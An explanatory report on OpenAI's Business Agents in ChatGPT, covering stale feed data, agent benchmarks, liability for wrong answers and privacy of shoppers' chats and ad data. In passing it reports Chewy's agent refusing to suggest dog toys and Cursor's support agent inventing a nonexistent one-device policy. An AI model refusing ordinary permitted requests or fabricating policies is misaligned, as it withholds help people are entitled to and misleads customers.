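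An agent for a large retailer almost certainly needs a search step of this kind. OpenAI recommends up to 500,000 items per feed file, and a large retailer may need several files. Giving a model all of that text for every question would be slow and expensive, and the text might not fit in the model's context window.

The reply can be wrong even if the shop has supplied everything correctly. The search might find the general returns policy but miss a separate page that excludes sale items. The model would then tell a shopper that a sale item can be returned when it can't, even though it accurately summarised the page it was given.

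The model might also fill a gap in the shop's data with something it learned in training. OpenAI's sample row lists the mug as dishwasher-safe but contains nothing about microwaves. Many glazed ceramic mugs are microwave-safe, so a model could easily tell the shopper that this one is too. A mistake like this is hard to notice because the rest of the reply is right. The shop could reduce the risk with a guideline against stating product features that are missing from its data, but a language model won't follow such an instruction every time.

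OpenAI may eventually let agents check some facts directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* state that Business Agents "may allow you to interact with Actions", the company's term for connections to outside services. Such a connection could look up current stock in the shop's system. For now this is only a possibility, and it goes beyond the abilities that Makhana Mornings reported at the launch.

### When a price changes after the last update

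Suppose the mug shop sends its feed at 6 a.m. with a price of $18. At 10 a.m. it raises the price on its website to $20. A shopper asks the agent for the price at 2 p.m.

If the agent takes prices only from the feed and OpenAI processes each update immediately, the answer a shopper gets depends on how the shop sends its data.

| How the shop updates its feed | Agent's answer at 2 p.m. | Price on the website |
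| --- | --- | --- |
| One full file each morning | $18 | $20 |
| A morning file and an API update just after 10 a.m. | $20 | $20 |
| A new full file every 15 minutes | $20 | $20 |

In the first case, the agent correctly reports the price in its data, but that price is four hours out of date. The agent may also read the live product page, and could then find the new price or have to choose between the two.

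The shopper loses little here, because they buy on the shop's website and see $20 before they pay. An outdated price can do more harm after a price cut. If the shop lowers the mug to $15 and the agent still gives $18, a shopper with $16 to spend will probably leave, and neither the shopper nor the shop will know that the old price lost the sale.

How often the agent has the wrong price depends on how often prices change. If a price changes at a random time of day, the next daily file arrives an average of 12 hours later. If the mug's price changes once in 30 days, the agent has the wrong price for 12 hours out of 720, or about 1.7% of the time. If the price changes every day, the agent is wrong about half the time. Updating the file every 15 minutes would cut that to about 0.5%. A daily file is therefore good enough for a small pottery but a poor choice for a retailer that constantly adjusts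 its prices.

These averages probably make the agent's answers look more reliable than they are, because prices and stock tend to change when many people are shopping. If a sale starts at midnight and the next file goes out at 6 a.m., the agent will quote the old prices to customers who shop as soon as the sale starts. Popular items may also sell out hours before the feed shows it.

Answers about policies are less often out of date, since policies rarely change, but a wrong one can cost the shopper more. The checkout page normally shows the right price, but it may not show that a sale item is non-returnable, so the shopper may learn this only when they try to send it back.

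### How well similar agents perform

Even an agent with perfect data may apply a shop's rules wrongly. Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, published a widely used test of this, tau-bench, in 2024. In its retail part, an AI agent receives a written store policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to exchange a keyboard but will accept only certain replacements. A program then checks whether the store's database ends up correct and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

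Yao and colleagues also measured consistency by running each task several times and calculating the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, a score written pass^k. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%.

The second figure matters to businesses because many customers will ask an agent the same question. If an agent answers a question about returns correctly 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that eight customers in a row get the right answer is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

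Models have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91.9% of the retail tasks in tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Labs have since released stronger models, which may well do better. Some of the remaining failures may be faults in the test. Anthropic described an airline task in which a customer wanted to change a basic-economy ticket, which the policy didn't allow. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, found that the policy did allow an upgrade to another cabin, after which the customer could change the flight. The test counted this as a failure. The solution would have helped the customer, though a real airline might have objected to it.

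These scores are difficult to apply to Business Agents. The tasks in tau-bench are harder in that the agent has to change orders, which Business Agents apparently can't do yet, but easier in that the store's database is always up to date. An agent could therefore score 100% and still quote a real shopper an outdated price. OpenAI might also run Business Agents on a smaller, cheaper model than the top-ranked ones, since it offers them free to a very large audience.

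Company agents sometimes invent policies. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched computers. The company's AI support agent told them by email that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users cancelled before the company apologised. The agent seems to have produced a plausible explanation for something it knew nothing about. One incident doesn't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows how quickly a wrong answer can spread when an agent gives it to many customers.

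A direct test of Business Agents wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could pick 100 products from a shop, ask its agent for the price and availability of each, and compare the answers with the shop's website at the same moment. They could test policies separately, using questions about exceptions, and repeat the tests on several days and with several shops. A sample of 100 would reveal a serious problem but could miss a small one. Even if the agent got every answer right, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

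### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

OpenAI's rules leave much of the responsibility for accuracy with the business. Its Business Agents policy requires agents to keep prices accurate, as Constantin reported. Its commerce policies also forbid merchants to misrepresent prices or availability, or to use misleading refund or return policies. That rule probably isn't aimed at a shop whose feed is a few hours behind, but OpenAI reserves the right to remove listings for any reason.

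In its service terms, updated three days after the launch, OpenAI tells users that other people create most Business Agents and that the agents may rely on content outside OpenAI's control. It advises people to use only agents they "know and trust". This is hard for shoppers who may have first heard of the company in a ChatGPT answer a minute earlier. OpenAI also offers beta services "as-is" and, where the law allows, makes no promise that they will be free of errors.

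The same terms make people who build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, solely responsible for output based on the content they supply. That clause doesn't mention Business Agents, which come under separate terms for Businesses in ChatGPT. But a 2025 copy of OpenAI's general business contract also makes customers solely responsible for judging the accuracy of output, so the terms for Business Agents are probably not much more generous.

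Shops that supply feeds make a stronger promise. Under the merchant feed terms OpenAI (2026) published in June, they guarantee that their information, including prices, "is and will remain complete, correct and current". These terms probably cover feeds for Business Agents too, since OpenAI describes them on its *Terms & policies* page as governing merchant feeds used with its services generally.

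On a literal reading, the mug shop breaks this promise from 10 a.m. until the next morning, even though it sends a full file every day, as OpenAI recommends. OpenAI is unlikely to pursue anyone over a $2 difference, but it can ask the merchant to help correct discrepancies between the feed and the website.

The promise matters more if a customer sues OpenAI. The merchant must cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs when a third party's claim relates to the merchant's content or to a breach of the terms. OpenAI limits its total liability to $1,000, as far as the law allows, so if an agent misread a correct feed and lost a shop many sales, the shop could expect little compensation. It is less clear who would pay if a customer sued OpenAI over such a misreading. OpenAI could argue that the claim related to the merchant's content, and the merchant could answer that the model had misread accurate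 content.

These contracts divide the costs between OpenAI and the business, but they don't determine what the business owes its customer. The best-known decision on that question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, where the airline explained that it didn't apply the reduction after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

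The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another.

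A shopper who buys a $300 tent because an agent wrongly says it can be returned within 60 days is in a similar position. Unlike Air Canada, the shop could argue that its agent runs in ChatGPT on a model supplied by OpenAI. But the shop chose to publish the agent, wrote its guidelines and let it answer under the shop's name, so it is reasonable to treat the answer as the shop's own, whatever the shop might later recover from OpenAI.

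For now only US businesses can publish agents, and the Canadian tribunal's ruling doesn't bind American courts or even other courts in British Columbia. A US judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

Some US states have since passed laws that rule out a defence like Air Canada's. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the system caused the harm autonomously.

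Neither law makes a shop automatically liable for everything its agent tells people. An American shopper claiming negligent misrepresentation would generally still have to show that they reasonably relied on the wrong answer and lost money as a result. The shop might reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, or that its correct returns policy was one click away. The tribunal rejected the second argument when Air Canada made it, but an American court might accept it.

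The shopper would also have to prove what the agent told them, which Moffatt could do easily with a screenshot. Shoppers who rely on an agent's answer about returns or warranties should save a copy, because a business that can't see the chat has no record of it.

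## What a business can see of its customers' chats

According to OpenAI, businesses can't read what shoppers write to their agents and get totals and general themes instead. OpenAI has made this promise in several places, and its scope varies with the wording.

### What OpenAI promises

The table below compares four statements. Constantin reported the launch statement and the rule on personal data, and Rijo described what OpenAI leaves out of its reports. Kaziukėnas saw the notice in his chat with Chewy's agent, and the table uses the wording that Schwartz published.

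| Statement | What businesses don't get | What they do get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's statement at the launch | Users' chats | Combined figures and common topics |
| Reports in Business Hub | The prompts behind each mention, and the chats | Counts of mentions and clicks |
| Notice to shoppers in the agent chat | "Your chats" and personal information | "Overall usage trends", which businesses can use to make their agents better |
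| Rule for Business Agents | Personal data, unless the user explicitly approves | Personal data the user has agreed to share |

"Your chats" in the notice could mean only chats with the agent, or also the ChatGPT conversation that led the shopper there. It probably means both, because the launch statement covers users' chats in general and Business Hub also doesn't show businesses the prompts that led to ChatGPT's own answers.

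Only the notice and the rule mention personal data. The rule lets a business receive it if the user approves, but the notice has no exceptions. OpenAI most likely wrote the notice to describe the default. If agents later take bookings, a hotel will need the guest's name, and the agent would have to ask before passing it on. That request may surprise a shopper who remembers only the notice.

If a shopper types "please call me about my broken tent" and adds a phone number, nobody at the company will read the message. A shopper who wants the company to see a complaint or other message needs to send it to the company directly, unless the agent explicitly offers to pass it on.

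The notice appears in the agent chat, but many of the figures in Business Hub come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to clean a mug and never opens a business's profile can contribute to a shop's figures without seeing the notice.

Businesses can check part of OpenAI's promise themselves, since they would notice customers' messages in Business Hub. Kaziukėnas found no prompts or user data in the charts he described before the launch. This is good evidence about what OpenAI shows businesses, but not about what OpenAI itself keeps.

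### The figures in Business Hub

OpenAI offers businesses counts of mentions and website clicks, and a list of discovery topics. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) also lists profile views. According to the notice in the agent chat, businesses will also get some information about how people use their agents.

A mention is roughly an appearance of the business in one of ChatGPT's answers. Kaziukėnas had seen the figure called "impressions", according to *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026). It was a daily count, shown as a chart, of the times a business appeared in ChatGPT's responses. Rijo pointed out that this left unclear whether a name in the text, a product card, a citation or a sidebar link would count.

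Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks* reports that a brand name alone doesn't count as a mention. If ChatGPT writes that "Chewy and Petco both sell this food" and attaches nothing to either name, the sentence may not count as a mention of either company. OpenAI probably requires something that ties the name to a particular business, such as a link or a card that opens its profile. This would be a sensible rule, because businesses often share names. Delta, for example, is both an airline and a brand of taps.

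Semrush sells tools that track brands in AI answers, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in OpenAI's free figures. If Semrush is right, the count understates how often ChatGPT names a business. The count could also rise without any change for the business, for instance if ChatGPT starts adding cards to names it used to leave as plain text.

Profile views are presumably the number of times people open the company's business profile. They would help a business judge whether shoppers can find its agent, because the button that starts a chat is on the profile. A shop with 5,000 mentions and ten profile views has little reason to spend days improving its agent's guidelines. It isn't clear whether one person who opens the profile three times counts as one view or three.

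Website clicks are the number of times people follow a link from ChatGPT to the company's website. Rijo notes that a click isn't a confirmed visit, since a person can close the page before it loads. The figure excludes people who read about a shop in ChatGPT and then type its web address, search for it on Google or walk in.

Discovery topics are, in OpenAI's words, "common themes across conversations where their website is cited". They come closest to showing what people discuss. But the definition covers only conversations that link to the business's website as a source, so it leaves out any that mention the business without citing it.

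Suppose the mug shop has a popular article on removing tea stains. ChatGPT may cite it to people who already own mugs and don't want another, and "removing tea stains" could become one of the shop's biggest topics. When ChatGPT recommends the shop based on a magazine's review, it may cite only the magazine. That conversation could add to the shop's mentions but not to its topics. The shop would be wrong to conclude from its topics that most people who hear about it are interested in tea stains.

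The figures on agents are the least clear. "Overall usage trends" could mean just the number of chats per day, or it could include the most common questions. The mug shop can't tell what to fix if it knows only that its agent had 200 chats last month, but if it also knows that many of those people asked about microwaves, it can add information about microwave use to its product data.

### An example with 690 mentions and 24 clicks

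Rijo illustrates the new reports with a business that had 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. These figures are probably invented, so they aren't a good benchmark for what a typical business can expect. OpenAI released pictures of the product at the launch, and Constantin labels the one of a business profile a mock-up. If Rijo's figures come from a chart in the same set, they are most likely made up too.

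The example still shows how little a business can learn from such figures. The business got about 3.5 clicks for every 100 mentions, but that isn't necessarily the percentage of people who clicked after seeing its name. If ChatGPT mentioned the business three times in each conversation and every mention counted, the 690 mentions came from only 230 conversations, and the 24 clicks amount to about 10 per 100 conversations.

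Real data from publishers confirms that the counting method matters. Rijo cites an article by Vincent Terrasi in Search Engine Journal about a confidential report that OpenAI gave to a small group of publishers. One large publisher's most successful page appeared in 185,000 distinct conversations in a month and got 3,800 clicks, a rate of about 2%. The 3.5% rate of the business in the example isn't necessarily better, since it may be based on mentions rather than conversations. People also have less reason to click on a news article once ChatGPT has summarised it than to click on a shop that sells what they want.

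The business can't tell what ChatGPT wrote about it either. Some of the 690 mentions might be recommendations, and others might be warnings about slow delivery. The business doesn't know which questions led to the mentions, which rivals ChatGPT named beside it or how often those rivals appeared without it. It also can't tell from these two numbers how many of the 24 clicks led to a sale.

Small numbers make changes hard to interpret. Suppose the business rewrites its product descriptions and gets 30 clicks in the next 28 days, up 25% from 24. If clicks arrive at random and the true average is still 24, the business will get 30 or more in about one period in eight. It would need several months of higher figures, or a much bigger jump, before the new descriptions became a convincing explanation.

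Even with larger numbers, mentions could rise for many reasons. More people may be asking about mugs before Christmas, OpenAI may have changed the model, or a competitor may have run out of stock. Kaziukėnas observed before the launch that the charts can't show why mentions or clicks rise or fall.

### How a reporting threshold works

When a business gets few clicks, a daily total can reflect a single person's click. The business in the example got fewer than one click a day. If the clicks were spread randomly, it would have had none on about 12 of the 28 days and exactly one on about ten. A daily chart would show one person's click on each of those ten days, but this is fairly harmless because the chart doesn't identify the person or reveal what they asked.

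Topics are more sensitive because they describe the content of conversations. The usual protection is a reporting threshold, which means the company running the system withholds any figure based on fewer than a set number of conversations or people. If the threshold is 50 and only 12 people ask a pet shop about putting a dog to sleep, the shop doesn't see the topic.

Google does this in Search Console, where website owners can see many of the searches that led people to their pages. Google says in its documentation that it leaves out searches made by no more than a few dozen people over two to three months. It still counts them in the totals, so an owner can often see that some searches are missing but not what they were.

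Discovery topics are harder for OpenAI to produce, because it has to reduce long conversations to short themes before it can count them. It is unclear how OpenAI does this. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one way in *Clio* (2024), a paper on a system for studying how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. The system then drops groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining groups for private information.

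The threshold on group size and the careful titles are both needed to protect customers' privacy. If a model titled a group of 60 conversations "Refunds, including Jane Smith's broken teapot", the title would identify a customer despite the group's size. If a group could consist of one person's chat, even a title that named no one could reveal what that person discussed.

### Using fake chats to get around a threshold

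A threshold protects customers' privacy less well when the business can add to the figures itself. Suppose Business Hub shows a topic, including one from agent chats, once 50 chats have touched on it. A customer has emailed the mug shop to ask whether its glaze contains lead. The owner suspects she is preparing a legal claim and wants to know whether she has also been questioning the agent.

The shop's staff start 49 chats with the agent about lead in the glaze. If nobody else has raised the subject, the count stays at 49 and the topic remains hidden. If the topic appears, at least one chat came from someone else. The owner can thus learn about a single chat, even though the system is designed to reveal only groups of 50 or more.

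The owner still can't read that chat, see who started it, or tell whether there was one outside chat or 30. To connect that chat with the customer, the owner has to guess from other knowledge, such as knowing that nobody else has ever asked about lead. That guess could easily be wrong, because the question might have come from a journalist or a worried parent.

The trick also works only if OpenAI's system places the staff's chats and the outsider's chat under the same topic and counts the staff's chats like anyone else's. The system might instead place some of the chats under "product safety". If it counts people rather than chats, the shop would need 49 separate accounts.

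Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't help much. The staff could ask about something no real customer would raise, adding one chat at a time until the topic appeared. If it first appeared after the fiftieth chat, they would know the threshold was fifty.

For most shops this would be a lot of work for very little information. The risk is more serious for an online service that has few customers and deals with sensitive subjects. If a small online law firm learns that someone asked its agent about suing their employer, it might have a good idea who it was.

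### Defences against this kind of inference

The best-understood defence is to add random noise, so that the system sometimes treats 49 chats as 52 or 46. Laplace noise, a common choice, usually changes a count by a little and occasionally by a lot. If the noise has a scale of 5, meaning it moves the count by 5 on average, a topic with 49 chats appears about 41% of the time and a topic with 50 appears 50% of the time. The mug shop's owner would often see the topic in either case, and so would learn very little about whether it had 49 chats or 50.

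This is the idea behind differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If one chat can change a count by 1, and the noise is Laplace noise of scale *b*, the probabilities with and without that chat differ by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). For a scale of 5, the maximum factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22, which matches the change from 41% to 50%.

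If the system drew new noise every day while the same chats stayed in the count, the owner could tell 49 chats from 50 by counting the days the topic appeared over a year. It would appear on about 149 days with 49 chats and about 183 days with 50, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The system can prevent this by keeping the same noise for the same data or by publishing less often. Noise also makes small counts less useful. An error of 5 hardly matters to a business with 690 mentions, but it would badly distort a figure of 24 clicks.

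Rounding is simpler but weaker, because it makes casual guesses harder without stopping someone who plans ahead. If a system rounds counts to the nearest ten, the staff can start 44 chats instead of 49. The count then shows as 40 if nobody else started a chat and as 50 if one other person also started one.

A delay makes it harder to match a figure to a particular customer. An owner who sees a topic appear the morning after an angry phone call has a strong clue about who raised it, but if the shop gets one report a month, the caller is one of many people who might have. However, the delay also means that an honest business must wait a month to learn that its agent keeps getting a question about delivery wrong.

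OpenAI could also exclude the company's own accounts from the count. This would stop the simplest version of the trick and make the figures more accurate, since businesses will test their own agents. But staff could use personal accounts or ask friends to help. Counting each person once, however many chats they start, would make cheating harder still.

It is unclear whether OpenAI uses any of these defences, or how high its threshold is. The description of insights that Schwartz quotes from the launch post gives no minimum and doesn't mention noise or rounding. "Common" in "common themes" suggests that OpenAI doesn't show a theme from a single conversation, but it could mean five conversations or 5,000. The figure of 24 clicks probably didn't come from a real account, so it can't be used to rule out rounding to the nearest ten.

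OpenAI could publish the threshold without weakening it much, because a business could easily discover it. Users would then know whether their question might show up after five similar ones or only after several hundred.

### How Google and Meta handle this

Google also has a product called Business Agent, announced in January 2026, which lets shoppers chat with a brand in Google Search and answers in the brand's voice. The first retailers to use it included Lowe's, Michaels, Poshmark and Reebok. Eligible US retailers switch the agent on and customise it in Merchant Center, the portal where they already manage their product listings.

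This is very similar to OpenAI's design, since both chats take place on the technology company's service and not on the retailer's website. Google also promised retailers "new customer insights" in the following months. It didn't say in the announcement whether these would include the text of conversations, so it is unclear whether Google's agent gives retailers more than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's promise may not apply to Google's agent, even though the two agents share a name.

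By contrast, when someone writes to a company on Meta's WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram, the messages normally arrive in the company's own inbox. An AI assistant replies for the company in that same conversation, where staff can generally read what the customer wrote and take over. WhatsApp has long told users in its privacy policy that several people at a business may see what they send it. On WhatsApp, the business also normally sees the customer's phone number, so it knows how to contact them again.

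When a shop can read its assistant's conversations, as on WhatsApp, both the shop and the customer benefit if something goes wrong. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong returns period, an employee can notice the mistake and correct it an hour later. The shop also has its own record of the conversation if there is a dispute. With a Business Agent in ChatGPT, the shopper would have to contact the shop and explain what the agent had told them.

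On WhatsApp, a business can link an embarrassing question to the shopper who asked it. OpenAI's design is better for someone who wants to ask whether an online pharmacy sells a head lice treatment without first giving it their phone number. A customer with a late parcel is better served by Meta's design, because the business needs to know who they are to help them.

### Do businesses need to see the prompts?

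Businesses can reasonably complain that it is hard to improve an agent without transcripts showing where it fails. Chewy's agent refused to suggest dog toys to Kaziukėnas, who posted about it publicly. If an ordinary shopper had got the same reply and simply left, Chewy would have had no transcript showing the problem. It might even have taken a rise in the number of chats as a sign that the agent was working well.

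Most published criticism so far concerns the charts of mentions and clicks rather than agents. In July 2025 the search consultant Glenn Gabe called for an "AI Search Console" that would show website owners how they appear in AI answers. Rijo judged that the tool Kaziukėnas had spotted covered only a narrow part of what Gabe wanted. The same objection applies more strongly to agents, because a company is responsible for much of what its agent gets right or wrong.

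Even businesses that pay for ads in ChatGPT can't see the queries that their ads match, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. OpenAI's system writes those queries, so a list of them wouldn't contain the user's exact words. Google gives its advertisers a report of the searches that triggered their ads, as long as enough people made them. Marketers who are used to that report will probably find OpenAI's approach frustrating.

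The main argument for hiding prompts from businesses is that people reveal a lot in them. Someone who would type only "waterproof mattress cover" into a search engine may tell ChatGPT that their father has dementia and has started wetting the bed, and that they can't afford much. They may be willing to share this with a chatbot but not want a mattress shop to read it.

Customers could still be identified from their chats if their names were removed. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for research, after replacing their names with numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, Thelma Arnold of Lilburn, Georgia, partly from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. Chatbot conversations tend to be longer and contain more context than searches, so they are probably easier to trace.

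These are strong reasons not to give businesses everyone's prompts, but they don't rule out more helpful statistics. OpenAI could tell the mug shop that its agent had no information for about a fifth of the questions it received, many of them about microwaves. With a sensible threshold, this would reveal hardly anything about any one shopper, and the owner would learn what to add to the product data.

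Until then, businesses can get some of the same information elsewhere. Kaziukėnas suggested combining the charts with outside tools that track how ChatGPT answers a fixed set of prompts. Those prompts come from the tool or the business, so they may not resemble what real customers ask. The shop's own email is probably a better guide to what people ask its agent. If ten customers a week email to ask whether a mug can go in the microwave, some of the people talking to the agent are almost certainly asking too.

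OpenAI could also let shoppers choose to share a chat. Someone who got a wrong answer about returns could review the conversation, then press a button to send only that conversation to the shop. This would fit the existing rule that sharing personal data needs explicit approval. The shop would mostly receive chats from annoyed customers, which are unrepresentative but are the ones it most needs to read.

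## What OpenAI keeps and how a shopper's data can still reach a business

The notice in Chewy's agent chat is a promise about what businesses can see. OpenAI has the whole chat because its systems write the agent's replies. A privacy policy that predates the agents mostly determines what OpenAI may do with the text.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) dates from 10 September, two months before the launch, and doesn't mention Business Agents. It covers what people type into OpenAI's services, the files they upload and the messages they exchange with other users, which is almost certainly broad enough to include agent chats. But the policy doesn't apply to content that OpenAI processes on behalf of business customers, such as companies that build their own software on its models, and a shop that publishes an agent might count as such a customer. The ordinary policy probably still applies,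 because OpenAI won't let the shop read the chats, and it would normally do so if they were the shop's own data.

### What happens to the text of a chat

The rules below come from the privacy policy and from *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for users. Both cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and neither mentions agent chats.

| | What OpenAI may do with an ordinary chat | What the user can change |
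| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Keep it until the user deletes it, then remove it within 30 days | Delete the chat, or use a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI deletes within 30 days |
| Training | Train its models on it | Opt out of training |
| Memory | Save details from it and refer to it in later chats | Turn memory off, delete memories or use a Temporary Chat |
| Ads on the Free and Go plans | Choose ads using the current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats and memory | Turn off "Past chats and memory", or personalisation as a whole |

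The same rules probably apply to agent chats, which take place in the same accounts, though this is least certain for memory. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's own answers as independent of businesses, so it might keep agent chats out of memory to stop a shop's sales talk from influencing those answers. It already keeps a user's ad clicks out of memory. A shopper could check by telling an agent one odd detail, then asking ChatGPT about it in a new conversation.

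Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. If the user allowed training, OpenAI may already have separated a copy from the account, and it doesn't promise to delete that copy. Opting out before starting a chat is therefore safer for people who don't want it used for training. OpenAI can also keep deleted data for longer to handle fraud or security problems, or to meet legal duties. It is unclear whether shoppers can use a Business Agent in a Temporary Chat, which would otherwise suit sensitive questions.

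People may read chats too. *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, a September 2026 article in Tom's Guide, reported on an investigation by the news site 404 Media. It appeared eight weeks before the launch, so it isn't evidence about agent chats in particular. But the privacy policy would allow contractors to read them, because OpenAI may give personal data to vendors who work on its instructions. OpenAI also monitors content for fraud and misuse.

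Shoppers should assume that someone working for OpenAI could read what they tell an agent. If contractors read chats to improve the models, opting out of training should keep a chat away from them. Opting out wouldn't prevent a review for fraud or abuse.

OpenAI says administrators of a company's ChatGPT account may be able to access the content of its members' accounts. If an employee used a work account to ask a law firm's agent about suing their employer, the employer might be able to read the chat, even though the law firm couldn't. It isn't clear whether Business Agents are available in work accounts, but a personal account is safer for such questions.

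### Ads and the agent chat

On the Free and Go plans, a chat with one shop's agent could influence which ads the shopper sees later. If OpenAI treats agent chats like other past chats, someone who asks the mug shop's agent about wedding presents might see an ad for a rival shop's mugs the next day.

Turning off "Past chats and memory" should prevent this. Turning off personalisation altogether also stops OpenAI from using the person's history with ads, though it still uses the current conversation. Users can delete their ads data without deleting any chats. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that OpenAI added an explicit statement to its September privacy policy that it collects Free and Go users' ads history and interests.

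In a 23 October version of the help page, OpenAI also tells people who message an advertiser through an ad that the advertiser "will only see the messages you send them directly". This means the advertiser does see those messages, which conflicts with the notice in Chewy's chat if the ad leads to a Business Agent.

OpenAI was already testing sponsored agents in October, so the sentence may have described them. It may also refer to a different kind of messaging, such as a conversation with a company's staff. The notice deserves more weight because it is newer and appears in the chat. But Kaziukėnas opened Chewy's agent from its profile, so his test doesn't show what people see when they arrive through an ad. People who arrive that way can check for the notice before typing anything private.

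### What a click tells the shop

OpenAI's promise covers the chat but not the shop's website. When a shopper follows a link from the agent, the site receives their IP address, their browser type, the time and the page they opened, as any website would. It can also store a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the browser later.

The link will often show that the visitor came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT has long added the label "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to links in its own answers, and the agent's links may well carry a similar one. Shoppers can avoid the label by typing the shop's address themselves.

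The page a shopper opens can also reveal what they asked about. If an online pharmacy's agent sends someone to the page for a head lice treatment, the pharmacy can make a good guess at their question without seeing the chat.

Links in ads contain more information. Companies can add their own tracking labels to an ad's link, according to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. These labels are fixed, so they are the same for everyone who clicks that link. OpenAI also adds a click reference called "oppref", according to its *Conversion Measurement*. The shop can store this reference with a later order to show that the buyer had clicked an ad in ChatGPT, but it can't use the reference to look up the buyer's account or conversation.

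An advertiser may still learn something about the conversation from the labels it puts on its ad links. OpenAI lets advertisers describe the conversations in which their ads would be relevant. The mug shop could set up one group of ads for conversations about weddings and another for people moving into their first flat, with a different label on each group's links. When a customer clicks a wedding ad and buys a mug, the shop has that label along with the customer's name and address, so it can guess that the customer had been asking ChatGPT about a wedding.

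The guess could be wrong, because OpenAI treats these descriptions as hints and also uses other signals to place ads. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, which rules out some of the worst cases. Its examples include personal health, mental health and politics, but not divorce or debt.

### What the shop reports back to OpenAI

Shops that advertise in ChatGPT can also send OpenAI information about their customers to help it work out which ads led to sales. One tool for this is a pixel, a short script that runs on the shop's web pages. According to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, the script can report which pages and products someone viewed, what they put in the basket and what they ordered, with the price. It can also report sign-ups and appointments.

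The shop can add the customer's town and postcode, along with hashed versions of their name, email address and phone number. Hashing turns text into a fixed-length string, in this case 64 characters long. Nobody can simply run the calculation backwards, but the same email address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its account holders' email addresses and look for matches.

Hashing therefore protects an address much better from a stranger who intercepts the data than from OpenAI. It protects phone numbers even less, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit US numbers and a good graphics card could hash all of them in seconds.

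The US Federal Trade Commission has treated this kind of matching as a privacy problem. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sending customers' hashed email addresses to Facebook after promising to keep their health data private. Facebook could match the addresses to its users and learn that they had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. A pharmacy's orders might be about as sensitive as therapy records, though a mug shop's are much less so.

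Shops don't have to set up this matching. According to OpenAI, the pixel can automatically detect customer details entered in forms on the shop's website and hash them in the browser before sending them. OpenAI made this the default for new pixels and scheduled it for existing ones from 17 August 2026, unless the advertiser opted out. So even a customer who checks out as a guest can provide the details needed for a match.

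The pixel stores the click reference in a cookie for 30 days and a random browser reference for 365 days. Apple's Safari browser cuts both to seven days, according to Addingwell, which sells software for managing such data. Its product avoids Safari's limit by having the shop's server set the cookies, and keeps both references for 365 days. A shop that uses it can connect an order to an ad click from almost a year earlier, although OpenAI may not count a sale that long after the click.

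The other reporting tool is a direct connection between the shop's server and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Conversions API* describes how a shop can use it to send the contents and value of an order, along with the customer's IP address and hashed details. The shop can also report purchases made by phone or in a physical shop. Because these reports come from the shop's server, an ad blocker that stops the pixel can't block them.

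OpenAI recommends that shops report all such events, not only those with a click reference, so that it can count people who saw an ad and bought something within a day without clicking. As a result, OpenAI may also receive reports about customers who never saw an ad, including some who have never used ChatGPT.

OpenAI has quickly expanded the range of data it accepts from shops. In an August 2026 version of the same documentation, it told shops not to send phone numbers, even hashed ones. It now accepts hashed phone numbers and names.

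In return, advertisers get totals such as views, clicks, spending and sales. Some of the sales figures may be estimates based on patterns in other customers' purchases. OpenAI says the reports are designed to show how a campaign performs, not what individuals do.

OpenAI says it doesn't currently use data from either tool to personalise what individual users see. But shops can already opt an event out of "future user-level personalization", and events are not opted out by default. This suggests that OpenAI has considered such personalisation, though it doesn't prove that it has definite plans. The Keyword reports that OpenAI formally disclosed its advertising data practices in a privacy policy update on 30 April. In the current policy, OpenAI gives purchases from advertisers as an example of information it could receive.

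### One purchase from chat to checkout

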